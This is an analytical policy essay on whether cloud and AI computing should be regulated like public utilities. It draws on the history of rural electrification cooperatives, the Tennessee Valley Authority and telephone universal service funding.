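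Ramzanali would separate computing infrastructure, and the development tools sold with it, from AI models, AI applications and finished software. He argues that shareholders might gain, because they would receive shares or money in exchange for the cloud business, and some customers who now avoid buying from a competitor would come back. The parent company might lose more than he suggests. Google designs chips, data centres and models to work together, and Yoo cites surveys which found that combining such stages in one company usually makes it more efficient and often benefits consumers. The FCC concluded in its third Computer Inquiry, in 1986, that accounting and access rules could replace the separate companies it had required.

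Separation also leaves two gaps. An independent cloud company that earned 40 percent of its revenue from one AI laboratory would still have a strong reason to serve that laboratory before the start-up. Ramzanali's proposal also exempts private clouds, the computers that a company runs only for itself. Google DeepMind already used about a third of Google's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If Google considered its models more valuable than its cloud business, it could stop renting chips to outsiders and keep them for its own work, which would leave the start-up with one fewer supplier.

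### Resilience standards

When many organisations rely on a few cloud providers, a failure at one of them can ground flights and disrupt hospitals. A US council of financial regulators has called banks' dependence on the largest providers a potential risk to financial stability. Resilience standards could require a provider to test its recovery plans, report outages and keep spare capacity. They could also stop it from restoring its own AI service after an outage before those of start-ups that use its cloud.

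The right reliability standard depends on how the chips are used. Backing up the start-up's 1,000 chips with 100 spares would cost it $1.75 million a year. That money would be wasted during training, which can resume from a saved copy of the model, but might be worth spending once law firms relied on the product in court. A uniform rule would also be hardest on small providers, which have fewer sites to share the load.

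Standards for cloud providers would not prevent every failure that people blame on the cloud. *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, a plan from the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. A security company caused that outage by sending a faulty update to computers running Windows, many of which were in offices and airports rather than a hyperscaler's data centre. The EU already has a narrower system for finance. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, European supervisors have directly overseen Amazon, Google and Microsoft since November 2025 as critical suppliers to banks and insurers.

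### Two blueprints

Ramzanali turns his proposals into a draft federal bill. The Open Markets Institute describes a broader system with a dedicated regulator but gives less legal detail.

| Tool | Ramzanali's draft bill | Open Markets Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | Bans discrimination in access, with no separate duty | Access for all comers |
| Non-discrimination | Covers access, price and quality, including for the provider's own businesses | Fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms |
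| Price control | None, but providers must publish their prices | No formula, though terms must be fair |
| Portability and interconnection | Required, at no charge | Required |
| Structural separation | All cloud infrastructure providers, within 12 months | Dominant technology companies |
| Resilience | Cloud computing becomes a "critical infrastructure" sector | Regular audits and stress tests |

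The bill would apply to cloud providers of any size. Ramzanali argues that a threshold is unnecessary because small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and new entrants should meet the same standards. This seems a mistake, because a new provider may need low introductory prices to win customers from Amazon, and the bill bans volume discounts, free credits and bundles that combine cloud services with unrelated products. The ban on volume discounts would also forbid price cuts that reflect real savings, such as the cheaper financing that comes with a five-year contract.

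Other provisions would also help the start-up. The provider could not give its affiliates priority for scarce chips, and it could use private information about its customers only to run and improve its cloud services. It would have to publish all prices and its rules for allocating limited supply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would decide each year which products must work together, based on how widely people use them and what is technically feasible. The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could all enforce the law, and the start-up could sue for three times its losses.

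Because the bill has no price control, it depends heavily on separation. If Congress dropped separation, the provision cloud companies would fight hardest, a hyperscaler could use the uniform high price that Yoo describes. With separation in place, a cloud company with few competitors could still overcharge, but it would no longer gain by weakening the start-up. The critical infrastructure label would help the government track data centres, share information about threats and direct cloud capacity to defence in an emergency, but it would not in itself set any standard for reliability. The bill also limits ownership by foreign adversaries and requires checks on the identity of foreign customers.

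The Open Markets Institute also proposes environmental reporting and public investment. Governments would move some of their spending away from the three largest providers and fund public computing for researchers, non-profits and start-ups that the market serves badly. A dedicated regulator could adjust its rules as the technology changed, which is hard to do with a statute. But it would need staff who understand chip clusters as well as the companies' engineers do, and setting a fair price would involve the same difficulties as any other price control.

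Nie and colleagues would start with the state commissions that already oversee electricity. The commissions have experience with pricing disputes, and advocates could work through them without waiting for Congress. However, a start-up in Texas may train its model in Virginia for customers in 50 states, and providers could build wherever the commission was most lenient.

### The law in December 2026

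The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, regulates how customers switch cloud providers, whatever the provider's size. A customer can leave with no more than two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within 30 days, or seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027 providers can't charge for switching, although they may still recover the cost of transfers for customers who use two clouds at once. The start-up would therefore save its $100,000 egress fee in Europe. The act does not ban penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a commitment to spend millions could still keep the start-up with its current provider.

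On 8 December 2026 the European Commission also made Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on companies that many businesses need to reach customers. They are the first cloud services to receive this status and have six months to comply. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites their size, their lead of nearly two decades and the technical features that make it hard for customers to leave. Neither service met the act's usual numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The decision does not cover Google's cloud.

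If Amazon and Microsoft were designated as gatekeepers, they could not use the non-public data the start-up generates on their clouds to compete with it, or impose disproportionate conditions for ending the service. But the start-up still could not demand chips on fair terms, because the act's duty to give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access applies only to app stores, search engines and social networks. The Open Markets Institute's *Taming the Hyperscalers* asks the EU to create such a duty for cloud providers and to move towards separating the cloud businesses from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Commission is also investigating whether the act's existing obligations suit cloud computing.

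Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in the cloud market was not working well and called for further investigations of AWS and Microsoft, according to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*. These could lead to "strategic market status", which allows the CMA to write rules of conduct for a single company. In October 2026, the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) recommended that status for Microsoft's business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, reports that the CMA is examining switching, bundling and the treatment of rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The status might help the start-up sell its product to lawyers who work in Microsoft Word, but not help it rent chips. On the day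 it published the proposal, the CMA also said that AWS and Microsoft could do more to help customers switch or combine clouds, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

The United States has mostly investigated cloud providers rather than regulated them. The FTC collected evidence on cloud computing in 2023, was examining Microsoft's bundling by late 2024 and reported on cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers in January 2025. Congress considered several bills on dominant digital platforms in 2021 but did not pass them, and it does not appear to have passed a general law on cloud competition since. Existing antitrust law would give limited help to a start-up that a cloud provider refused to serve, because American courts have grown reluctant to make companies deal with their competitors.

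### Whether cloud computing suits common carriage

Yoo concludes from the history of telecommunications that common carriage works best when the product is a commodity, it connects to other products in simple ways, the technology is uniform and stable, the network is complete, and demand for each company's service is steady. Water and electricity nearly meet these conditions, but Yoo doubts that broadband does.

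Cloud computing as a whole meets none of the five conditions well. Ramzanali counts 356 products at AWS, over 300 at Azure and over 150 at Google. New chips arrive constantly, and total capacity is still growing fast. Nie and colleagues reply that computing power is easy to measure and that the cloud can, or should, offer every customer the same neutral service. Their argument is fairly convincing if the product is an hour on a named chip. But 1,000 H100s wired together are worth more to a developer than 1,000 scattered ones, so a regulator would be wrong to price them equally. Ramzanali also believes nobody can yet separate basic infrastructure from the development tools sold with it, so a rule limited to plain chip-hours would be hard to write.

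Opponents also argue that the market has enough competition without utility rules. Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive about two-thirds of cloud revenue, but AI developers can also rent from Oracle, CoreWeave and other specialists. The largest companies are building data centres at great expense, which monopolists trying to keep supply scarce would not usually do. But British regulators found higher profits than they would expect in a competitive market, and many of the smaller suppliers have conflicts of interest. CoreWeave's investors, for example, include Nvidia and OpenAI.

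Companies with a stake in the outcome have paid for some of the research. AWS commissioned *The European telecoms regulatory framework* (Abecassis, Ryder and colleagues, 2024) from the consultancy Analysys Mason to assess whether European telephone rules suit the cloud. The report concludes that they don't and that extending them could harm consumers and businesses. The Open Cloud Coalition, whose members include Google, sponsored a study of customer choice by the think tank ECIPE (2025). *Public Cloud Providers*, by Moran and Schulze, members of an industry group with the opposite view, finds "striking" similarities between the cloud and energy markets. The AWS report's basic argument resembles Yoo's and doesn't depend on who paid for it, but its forecast of harm deserves more caution.

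Yoo's conditions are the strongest objection to setting prices for hundreds of changing products. They matter much less for rules that bar a provider from using a customer's private data against it, or that require the provider to publish how it allocates scarce chips, because those rules don't require a uniform product. Such rules would still protect the start-up from some of the worst things its supplier could do.

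### A fair price and an affordable one

A duty to serve protects customers who can pay and might otherwise be refused, but it doesn't help people who can't pay. The 50,000 GPU-hours in the American research cloud's sample request would cost $100,000 at $2 an hour. If regulation cut the price by a quarter, they would still cost $75,000, and many academics have no cloud budget. A regulator could order a lower price for researchers, but other customers or taxpayers would have to cover the difference, as they do with telephone subsidies.

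Strict equality can make computing less affordable. Start-ups, students and researchers now get much of their cheap cloud time through free credits. Ramzanali would ban these credits because they draw in customers who have not yet compared providers. Read literally, the ban might also stop Microsoft and other companies from donating cloud time to the public research cloud. Congress could exempt donations that a public body allots, so that researchers would keep the free time but providers would not choose who receives it.

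## How electricity reached rural households

Advocates of a right to AI often compare it with electricity, which reached most American farms only after the federal government helped finance the lines. In 1935, 744,000 US farms, or 10.9 percent, had power from a central station, compared with about 90 percent in Germany and Japan, according to RE Magazine, a publication for electric cooperatives. By 1953 the American figure was over 90 percent, according to NRECA, the cooperatives' national association. The government mainly provided loans, which borrowers repaid with interest, so the programme differed from a free allotment.

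### Why the lines stopped outside town

By 1930, about 85 percent of American nonfarm homes had electricity. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) quotes a 1925 trade journal's estimate that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only three in rural areas. At $2,000 a mile, the line would cost $20 for each of 100 city customers and $667 for each of three farms. Companies that did serve farmers usually made them pay for construction and charged them more for power than they charged customers in town.

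Early trials gave power companies mixed evidence. The industry's trade association supervised the building of lines to 359 families and lost $8,000 on a $94,000 investment. At Red Wing, Minnesota, however, a few farms with a full set of appliances and machines used 50 percent more electricity than the organisers had predicted. Most companies remained pessimistic. In 1935, when 89 percent of farms had no electricity, an industry committee told the government that very few of them needed it for major work. Morris Cooke, who ran the new federal programme, thought it was nonsense to say that farmers couldn't afford power. According to the Rural Electrification Administration's own history, *Rural Lines—USA*, he cited a survey of the Mississippi Valley in which seven farms had cars for every one that had electricity.

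Electric companies had little competition outside the cities. In the 1920s they hurried to claim urban customers before their rivals did. By the 1930s many belonged to large holding companies, which faced less pressure to expand into the countryside, according to Econ Focus' *Electrifying Rural America* (2020).

### How a cooperative got its loan

President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935, and Congress established it in law a year later. It lent money for up to 25 years at about 3 percent, close to the government's own borrowing rate, and the 1936 act required it to favour public bodies and non-profit groups. It also made loans for wiring houses and buying appliances. Few private utilities applied, partly because the REA insisted on low rural prices. About 90 percent of its money went to electric cooperatives, which are non-profit companies owned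 by their customers, with one vote per customer. By 1940 the REA had lent more than $277 million to as many as 600 cooperatives in 44 states, according to *Meet Mr. Kilowatt* in Technology's Stories.

A cooperative often began with a few neighbours, who signed up members at $5 each, marked the houses on a road map and persuaded landowners to let the line cross their property for free. If they found three members per mile, the REA was likely to approve a loan. Its engineers made the lines cheaper by using stronger wire, which needed 18 poles a mile instead of 30, and by sending crews along the road one after another, each doing a single job. The cost per mile fell from $1,500–$2,000 to less than $825 by 1939.

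*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) describes a typical project that borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers. The repayments were $1,091 a month, or $1.36 per customer. At 5 percent interest, the usual rate on a farm mortgage, they would have been $1.68 per customer, so the interest subsidy saved each customer about 32 cents a month.

About three-quarters of a cooperative's payments went to electricity, which cooperatives mostly bought wholesale from private utilities. The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) rejected projects if the cooperative could not get a good price. If a utility asked too much, the REA could finance a generating plant for the cooperative. The threat of this was usually enough to get a better price, and less than 4 percent of the money the REA lent went into such plants.

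Borrowers repaid nearly all of their loans. At the end of 1942, only 0.7 percent were behind on the principal, and more than half were ahead of schedule. The programme therefore cost taxpayers little beyond the salaries of the engineers, lawyers and trainers who helped the cooperatives.

At first, the programme did not guarantee individual farmers a connection. A man in Georgia tried to join his cooperative for $5 and learned that his house was too far from the line, so he would have to pay $165 for an extension. He spent $50 on moving the house instead. Cooper (2013) explains that in the 1940s cooperatives adopted the principle of area coverage, under which any customer in a cooperative's area should be able to get service at the same cost. This came much closer to an entitlement, and it meant that customers on busy roads paid part of the cost of reaching isolated farms.

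### Spite lines

Some private utilities tried to take the customers on the busy roads by building "spite lines", sometimes almost overnight, through the best part of the area a new cooperative planned to serve. If a utility took 200 of the 800 customers in the typical project, the remaining 600 would still owe $1,091 a month, so each customer's share would rise from $1.36 to $1.82. The cooperative would also be left with the customers who cost the most to reach.

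Utilities also sent representatives to cooperatives' meetings to raise doubts about what farmers would owe if the project failed. Members risked only their $5 fee, but the warnings delayed some cooperatives and prevented others from forming.

The conflict between commercial power companies and cooperatives lasted for decades. According to RE Magazine, by 1962 Alabama Power had spent more than $500,000 on a second line along the main street of Samson, Alabama, and had persuaded 200 of the local cooperative's 800 customers in town to switch. The company had therefore spent more than $2,500 for each customer it gained. The magazine takes the cooperatives' side, and the company may have hoped to win all 800 customers, but even then it would have spent more than $625 on each. Competition helped some farmers, because commercial companies built rural lines that they might otherwise have put off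 for years.

### City monopolies and the Tennessee Valley

Most city households instead got electricity from a private company with an exclusive territory and prices controlled by a state commission, though some towns owned their own utility. *Production and Distribution of Electric Energy* (1961), a law review article, gives the usual justification that competition would raise costs and regulation would prevent the abuses of monopoly. Samuel Insull, a leading utility executive, had a more self-interested reason for supporting state commissions. According to the libertarian magazine *Reason*, he told other owners that prices would be higher under regulation than under full competition. The proposals to regulate cloud providers as utilities follow this model, which worked for people who lived close together and could pay but left most farms without power for decades.

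The government also produced electricity itself. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that built dams and sold their power at reduced rates, mainly to municipal utilities and cooperatives in one of the country's poorest regions. It also built roads, flood defences and a 650-mile navigation canal. Unlike the REA, it depended on large federal transfers, about $20 billion between 1934 and 2000 (in 2000 dollars). In the early 1950s the subsidy was worth about $750 a year to a typical household in the region, or a tenth of its income. Public computing centres resemble the TVA more than the REA, since the government pays for the equipment and doesn't expect the money back.

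### What electricity did for rural America

The REA preferred places near the existing grid, because lines there cost less, so the counties that received loans already differed from the others. Kitchens and Fishback compared changes in 1,377 counties with small populations during the 1930s with the amount the REA had lent per farm in each, adjusting for distance from the grid and other New Deal spending. As a check, they tested whether the later loans were associated with changes in the 1920s, before the REA existed, and found no significant link.

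The average loan raised the value of a county's farm output by about 3 percent and the value of its farmland and buildings by nearly 5 percent, and it lowered infant mortality by about 4 percent. The loans had little effect on business outside farming. These are averages for whole counties, and most American farms still had no electricity in 1940, so the effect on a farm that was connected was presumably larger.

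Lewis and Severnini followed 2,162 rural counties for much longer. They used the opening of large power plants between 1930 and 1960, which brought some counties closer to a source of electricity than others. Companies chose the sites mainly for fuel, cooling water and access to urban customers, and rural users took less than a tenth of the output, so rural growth probably didn't determine where the plants were built. Lewis and Severnini estimate from the rise in land values that a typical farm would have given up 24 percent of its annual income, about $2,400, to get electricity. At that rate, three farms together gained $7,200 a year, about what the REA spent to build a mile of line (both in 1990 dollars). A private company might not have been able to collect that money, because about 60 percent of the benefit was a more comfortable home, which brought in no cash.

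An early connection also had lasting effects. By 2000, counties whose distance to a power plant shrank mostly in the 1930s had 15 percent more people and 18 percent more jobs than similar counties where this happened in the 1940s or 1950s. Some of the early counties became suburbs and kept attracting residents long after everyone had electricity. But those residents might otherwise have settled in other counties, so these figures don't measure a gain for the whole country.

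In *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, Kline and Moretti (2013) compared the 163 Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) counties with similar counties elsewhere, including those in six regions where Congress considered creating similar authorities but never did. From 1940 to 1960, when the subsidies were largest, jobs in both farming and manufacturing grew by about 10 to 12 percentage points more per decade in the TVA region. After the subsidies ended, the extra farm jobs disappeared, but manufacturing kept growing faster than elsewhere.

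Kline and Moretti found that factories in the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) region became more productive by clustering together, but other regions lost as much as the TVA region gained. The TVA's national benefits of $23.8 billion still exceeded its costs of $17.3 billion because its infrastructure made workers more productive. Electricity was only part of that infrastructure, so the result can't be credited to cheap power alone.

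### What Kenyan households would pay

The American studies measure benefits after people had connected. *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019) first measures demand for connections, using an experiment in 150 rural communities in Kenya. Each community already had a transformer, but 94.5 percent of nearby households had no connection. The researchers chose 75 communities at random and offered households there one of three discounts for eight weeks. Households in the other 75 communities could connect at the normal price of $398.

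| Price of a connection | Households that accepted |
|---|---|
| $398 | 1 percent |
| $284 | 7 percent |
| $171 | 24 percent |
| Free | About 96 percent |

These responses imply that a connection was worth $147 to the average household. Supplying one cost an average of $1,226 in the experiment. If the utility had connected everyone in a community at once, the average cost would have been $739, still about $590 more than households thought a connection was worth.

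Many families didn't have the cash. In a survey, 58 percent said they would pay $171 for a connection, but only 27 percent said they would if they had to pay within six weeks. Yet even the answers given without a deadline imply that households valued a connection at about $447 on average, well below the cost of supplying one. Newly connected households spent only about $2 a month on electricity. After 16 and 32 months, Lee and colleagues found no meaningful effect on assets, spending, health or children's test scores.

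More time might not have helped much. Masselus (2024) studied 41 communities in rural Rwanda up to ten years after the grid arrived and found that almost half of the households still had no connection, while consumption among the rest was low and had not grown. A family that can afford only a light bulb and a phone charger gets little use from electricity. One likely reason American farmers got more from it is that they could borrow to buy appliances. They were also richer, and many had cows to milk by machine or chicks to keep warm.

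Willingness to pay for electricity depends on income as well as need, as do bids in Meta's proposed compute auction. Someone who believes electricity is a right could therefore accept all the Kenyan figures and still want the government to pay.

In the experiment, almost everyone offered a free connection accepted it, but they then used very little power. This suggests that the number of people who sign up is a poor measure of a programme's success. Many people would probably accept free AI credit too, even if it was worth little to them. Before starting a national scheme, a government could offer the credit to randomly chosen households at several prices and record how they use it.

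### Whether the same conditions hold for compute

The Rural Electrification Administration's success depended on a network that lasted for decades, a uniform product, cheap credit and local ownership. Computing power only partly meets these conditions.

A power line could serve customers for longer than its 25-year loan, but AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. Suppose a compute cooperative borrowed $10 million for chips at 3 percent over 25 years. After four years it would still owe $8.9 million for computing power that it could buy new for about $2 million if chips kept improving at the recent rate. A careful lender would want to be repaid within four years, which would raise the monthly payment from $47,000 to $221,000.

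Low interest rates also save borrowers less on short loans. Reducing the rate from 6 to 3 percent lowers the monthly payment by 26 percent on a 25-year loan, but by only 6 percent on a four-year loan. Low-interest loans would therefore help more with a data centre's building and power connection, which can outlast several generations of chips, but the chips are most of the cost.

Loans to households were important for rural electrification but would do little for AI. A farm family needed about $70 of wiring, plus appliances, before it could use electricity. Someone who already has a phone and an internet connection can start using a chatbot immediately, and the expense comes later and recurs every month. The REA's loans from 1935 to 1939 totaled about 0.3 percent of one year's GDP, and borrowers repaid nearly all of the money. A $10 monthly AI credit for every American would cost about 0.12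 percent of GDP every year, with no repayment.

Electricity from any plant could run the same iron or milking machine, so a cooperative could change its supplier without its members noticing. An hour of computing on a given type of chip is also fairly uniform, and a cooperative that ran an open model could move it from one cloud provider to another. But different models give different answers, and only the developer of a closed model can decide who may offer it. The Rural Electrification Administration could threaten to build a rival power plant, and a government could similarly threaten to run open models on its own chips. That threat would be weaker if the government had promised people a frontier model.

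Local ownership made the lines cheaper, because members gave land access for free, recruited their neighbours and read their own meters. A compute cooperative would not save on land access or meter reading, because it needs neither. A local one may also be too small to use its equipment well. If 800 members each used 75 seconds of H100 time a day, the average for OpenAI's users at the end of 2025, they would need less than one chip. A very large model can require a server with eight chips, enough for about 9,200 such members if they spread their use evenly over the day. A cooperative would therefore do better to recruit members across the country, who would keep their votes but would no longer be neighbours.

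Distance matters much less for compute than for electricity. Answering a question from a ranch in Montana costs about the same as answering one from Boston, so the expense that kept farms without electricity hardly exists for compute. The closest equivalent to isolated farms may be speakers of a rare language, because few people would share the cost of collecting text and adapting a model to it.

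Because computing power can be supplied from far away, it is also harder to finance area coverage, which means serving everyone in an area, including those who are expensive to serve. If a compute cooperative charged everyone the same fee to help cover that expense, members who were cheaper to serve could switch to a less expensive provider in minutes. The provider would not need to build a "spite line", as power companies did to take customers from rural electric cooperatives. Taxpayers would probably have to cover the extra cost.

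Public compute would give a region a smaller lasting advantage than the Tennessee Valley got from its dams. A factory had to be near the cheap power, but a company can rent chips in another state unless the government reserves them for local firms, as some Chinese cities do with their vouchers. Each house would still need an internet connection, which on a remote road can cost as much per customer as a power line once did.

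## Universal service in telephone and internet access

Telephones reached American farms well before electricity did. In 1920, 38.7 percent of farms had a telephone, according to *Universal Service in Telephone History* (Mueller, 1994), while only about a tenth had power from a central station 15 years later. Universal service now means a policy to make a basic service available and affordable to everyone. The United States funds it mainly with a levy on telephone companies, which Frazier also suggests as a way to fund his Token Floor.

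### Rival companies and unconnected telephones

AT&T and its local companies, together known as the Bell System, controlled the basic telephone patents until the patents expired in 1893 and 1894. In 1895 the United States had about 252,000 telephones, or one for every 276 people, and businesses had 90 percent of them. Rural areas had 62 percent of the population and 3 percent of the telephones.

Once Bell's patents expired, independent companies and groups of farmers built thousands of telephone systems, often in places Bell had ignored. Bell refused to connect its lines to theirs. By 1898 most independents no longer wanted a connection, because they thought they could beat Bell without one. In a town with two systems, a shopkeeper with a Bell telephone had to pay for a second telephone to take orders from farmers on the other system. About 12 percent of users in a typical city with evenly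 matched systems paid for both.

Mueller argues that this inconvenience made telephones spread faster. People wanted the system that let them reach the most people, so each company hurried to sign up customers before its rival did. Farmers became valuable customers because the merchants who sold to them would join the same system. Average local rates fell by more than half between 1894 and 1900, and Bell companies sometimes gave free service in cities where they were losing customers. By 1907 the independents had 49 percent of the country's telephones. In 1912 the United States had 8.8 telephones per 100 people, compared with 0.7 in Europe.

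Farm households were most likely to have telephones in the Midwestern states where the independents were strongest. In Iowa, 86 percent of farms had one in 1920. But Midwestern farmers were also fairly prosperous, and Americans were richer than most Europeans, so competition probably explains only part of these differences. Mueller's evidence on timing is stronger. Bell's network grew by about 5 percent a year just before the independents arrived, and its managers wrote that competition had pushed them to build lines they would not otherwise have built.

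### AT&T's "universal service" and the Kingsbury Commitment

Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, began using the phrase "universal service" in the company's annual report for 1907. He meant that anyone with a telephone should be able to call anyone else who had one, and he argued that only one company could make this work. He opposed laws that would force AT&T to connect its competitors, because connection would let them share the benefits of its larger network. In return for a monopoly, he was willing to let public commissions regulate AT&T's rates.

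In December 1913, while the federal government was considering an antitrust case against AT&T, company vice-president Nathan Kingsbury offered a settlement. Under the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T agreed to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and let independent companies use its long-distance lines. The long-distance arrangement excluded connections between exchanges less than 50 miles apart, and Mueller found no evidence that any independent company used it, although historians have often treated the commitment as the beginning of a connected national network.

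Many businesses disliked paying for two telephones, and cities and states increasingly allowed competing systems to merge. Kentucky held a statewide vote in 1918 on a constitutional amendment to permit such mergers. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law, which largely ended the competition.

The conventional account credits regulated monopoly with spreading telephone service. In that account, the Communications Act of 1934 made universal service a national goal, and regulators kept local rates low until 92 percent of households had a telephone, shortly before the government broke up AT&T in 1984. Mueller objects that the phrase "universal service" doesn't appear in the act and that Sam Rayburn, its sponsor in the House, said the act did not change existing law. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court instead traced the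 policy to the act's opening section, which told the new FCC to make service available "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States". The two readings are compatible if Congress stated an aim in 1934 but provided no money for it.

Under the monopoly, the share of farms with a telephone at first fell, reaching about 25 percent by 1940, partly because of the Depression. In 1949 Congress allowed the Rural Electrification Administration to lend money for telephone lines as well as power lines, and farm service recovered. Much of the early growth of rural telephony was due to competition, but cheap public loans and rising incomes helped to complete coverage.

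### How long-distance callers paid for local lines

A telephone line to a house costs about the same to provide whether the household makes one call a month or a hundred. The line carries both local and long-distance calls, so regulators had to decide how to divide its cost between the two services. Suppose a line costs $20 a month. If regulators assign $5 of that to long-distance service, the local company can charge the household $15, and people who make long-distance calls pay the other $5 through higher prices.

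Business customers similarly subsidised homes, and cities subsidised the countryside. The Supreme Court quotes a legal textbook's example of a large New York brokerage firm whose long-distance calls helped pay for local service in Fishkill, a small town up the Hudson River.

According to Mueller, regulators began deliberately using these charges to keep home telephones cheap only around 1970, when they adopted a formula called the Ozark plan. About 85 percent of households already had a telephone by then, so most of the savings must have gone to people who would have kept their telephones anyway.

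The arrangement also depended on limited competition. A new long-distance company that didn't have to contribute the $5 could undercut AT&T and take its best customers, much as the "spite lines" took customers from rural electric cooperatives. As long-distance competition grew in the 1980s, the FCC began charging long-distance companies directly to support expensive rural networks. It also started Lifeline, which reduces poor households' telephone bills.

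### The Universal Service Fund

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened more of the industry to competition and replaced the hidden subsidies with an explicit one. Every company that carries calls between states has to pay into what is now the Universal Service Fund. The fund spends about $8 billion a year on four programmes.

| Programme | Who benefits | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeline | Low-income households | Usually $9.25 a month off a telephone or internet bill |
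| E-Rate | Schools and libraries | 20 to 90 percent of the cost of eligible connections and network equipment |
| High Cost | Customers in rural and other expensive areas | Payments to companies so that they can charge rates close to those in cities |
| Rural Health Care | Rural hospitals and clinics | Connections at roughly city prices, for uses such as remote consultations |

A household qualifies for Lifeline if its income is no more than 135 percent of the federal poverty line or if it receives certain benefits, such as Medicaid. The household chooses a participating company, which takes the discount off the bill and claims the money from the fund. Each household can get only one discount. A school that applies to E-Rate invites bids and pays its share of the chosen supplier's bill. On a $100,000 contract, a school in a very poor district might pay $10,000 and one in a rich district $80,000.

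The High Cost programme pays the companies that run the networks. Some remote lines cost so much that in 2011 the FCC capped support at $250 per line per month. These payments are also hard to end. In late 2026 the FCC planned to vote on extending one set of rural payments for two years instead of letting it expire in December, according to Law360's *FCC To Vote On Extending Rural Broadband Support Fund*.

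### A levy on a shrinking base

Each quarter, the non-profit Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC) estimates what the programmes will cost and adds up the companies' revenue forecasts. The FCC reviews the figures and divides the cost by the revenue to get the "contribution factor", the percentage of their revenue that companies must pay. Companies may pass the charge on to their customers, and most do.

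The calculation also has to avoid charging the levy on money that companies collect to pay the levy. In the third quarter of 2026, companies' projected revenue was $7.22 billion, according to tlp.law's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor* (2026). An adjustment listed in USAC's *Contribution Factors* removed 27.8 percent of that, and the rate was 38.8 percent, which gives

$7.22 billion × (1 − 0.278) × 0.388 = $2.02 billion for the quarter

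The Universal Service Fund (USF) contribution rate rose to 42.0 percent for the last quarter of 2026, according to USAC's *Announcements* (2026). It will reach a record 48.3 percent in the first quarter of 2027, according to Neenan's *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (2026). A customer with $10 of interstate call charges will then pay up to $4.83 extra, compared with $2.52 at the start of 2022.

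The rate is rising mainly because the levy applies to interstate and international voice revenue, while people have moved to internet services it doesn't cover. This revenue has fallen by more than 47 percent since the end of 2015, according to an article reposted on longform.social. The levy probably speeds up the decline, because a charge of nearly half the price gives customers another reason to stop paying for calls. The fund now supports internet access more than telephone service.

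Like other critics, Westling (2026), in *A Floppy-Disk Fund for a Broadband World*, asks Congress to change how the fund raises money. Trade groups have suggested charging internet providers or large technology companies, and FCC chair Brendan Carr favours including the technology companies. A charge on internet service would have a much broader base but would raise the price of the service that the fund is meant to make affordable.

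The current base could not support a large AI programme. Adding the $40.8 billion token credit costed earlier to the fund's existing programmes would require raising the levy from 48.3 percent to almost 300 percent. A levy on AI companies would start with a growing base, but that base could erode in the same way if the law defined it too narrowly. For example, if Congress taxed chatbot subscriptions, companies could include the chatbot in an office software package or pay for it with advertising. A charge on a company's total revenue would be harder to avoid.

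### Two court cases

Consumers' Research, a non-profit group that has repeatedly sued over the levy, argued that the levy was a tax and that Congress couldn't let an agency set a tax without a numerical limit. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in June 2025. The 1996 act requires contributions to be "sufficient" for the programmes, which means the FCC may not collect more than the programmes need. It also identifies who should benefit and what kinds of service qualify. Congress could therefore pay for access to AI with a levy that has no fixed rate, if it described the recipients and the service about as clearly.

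The group then won on a narrower point in October 2026, when three judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the FCC had broken a 1945 law by creating USAC without specific permission from Congress. The decision, *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (Clement, 2026), cancelled the 38.1 percent rate for the last quarter of 2025. Companies still have to pay, but Consumers' Research has also challenged later rates, and Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, see no reason why the same argument wouldn't work against them.

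On 30 November the FCC asked all 17 judges of the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling could disrupt the fund as soon as it took effect, which was due the following week, according to Neenan (2026) in *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*. USAC had run the fund for almost 30 years. A law creating an AI access fund could avoid this problem by naming the body that would run it.

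### Connected schools and unchanged test scores

E-Rate began in 1998 with up to $2.25 billion a year, a large sum compared with what schools were spending on computing. American public schools spent an estimated $3.3 billion on computer hardware, software and training in 1999, according to NBER's *Government Internet Subsidies and Student Achievement*. Supporters of the programme expected the internet to transform education and feared that schools without it would fall behind.

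Goolsbee and Guryan (2006), in *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, studied the effects of school internet subsidies in California between 1996 and 2000. California had 13 percent of the country's public-school pupils and was the only state with full records of schools' internet access from before the programme (*World Wide Wonder?*, Education Next). Because poorer schools received larger discounts, Goolsbee and Guryan could examine how investment responded to the price each school faced.

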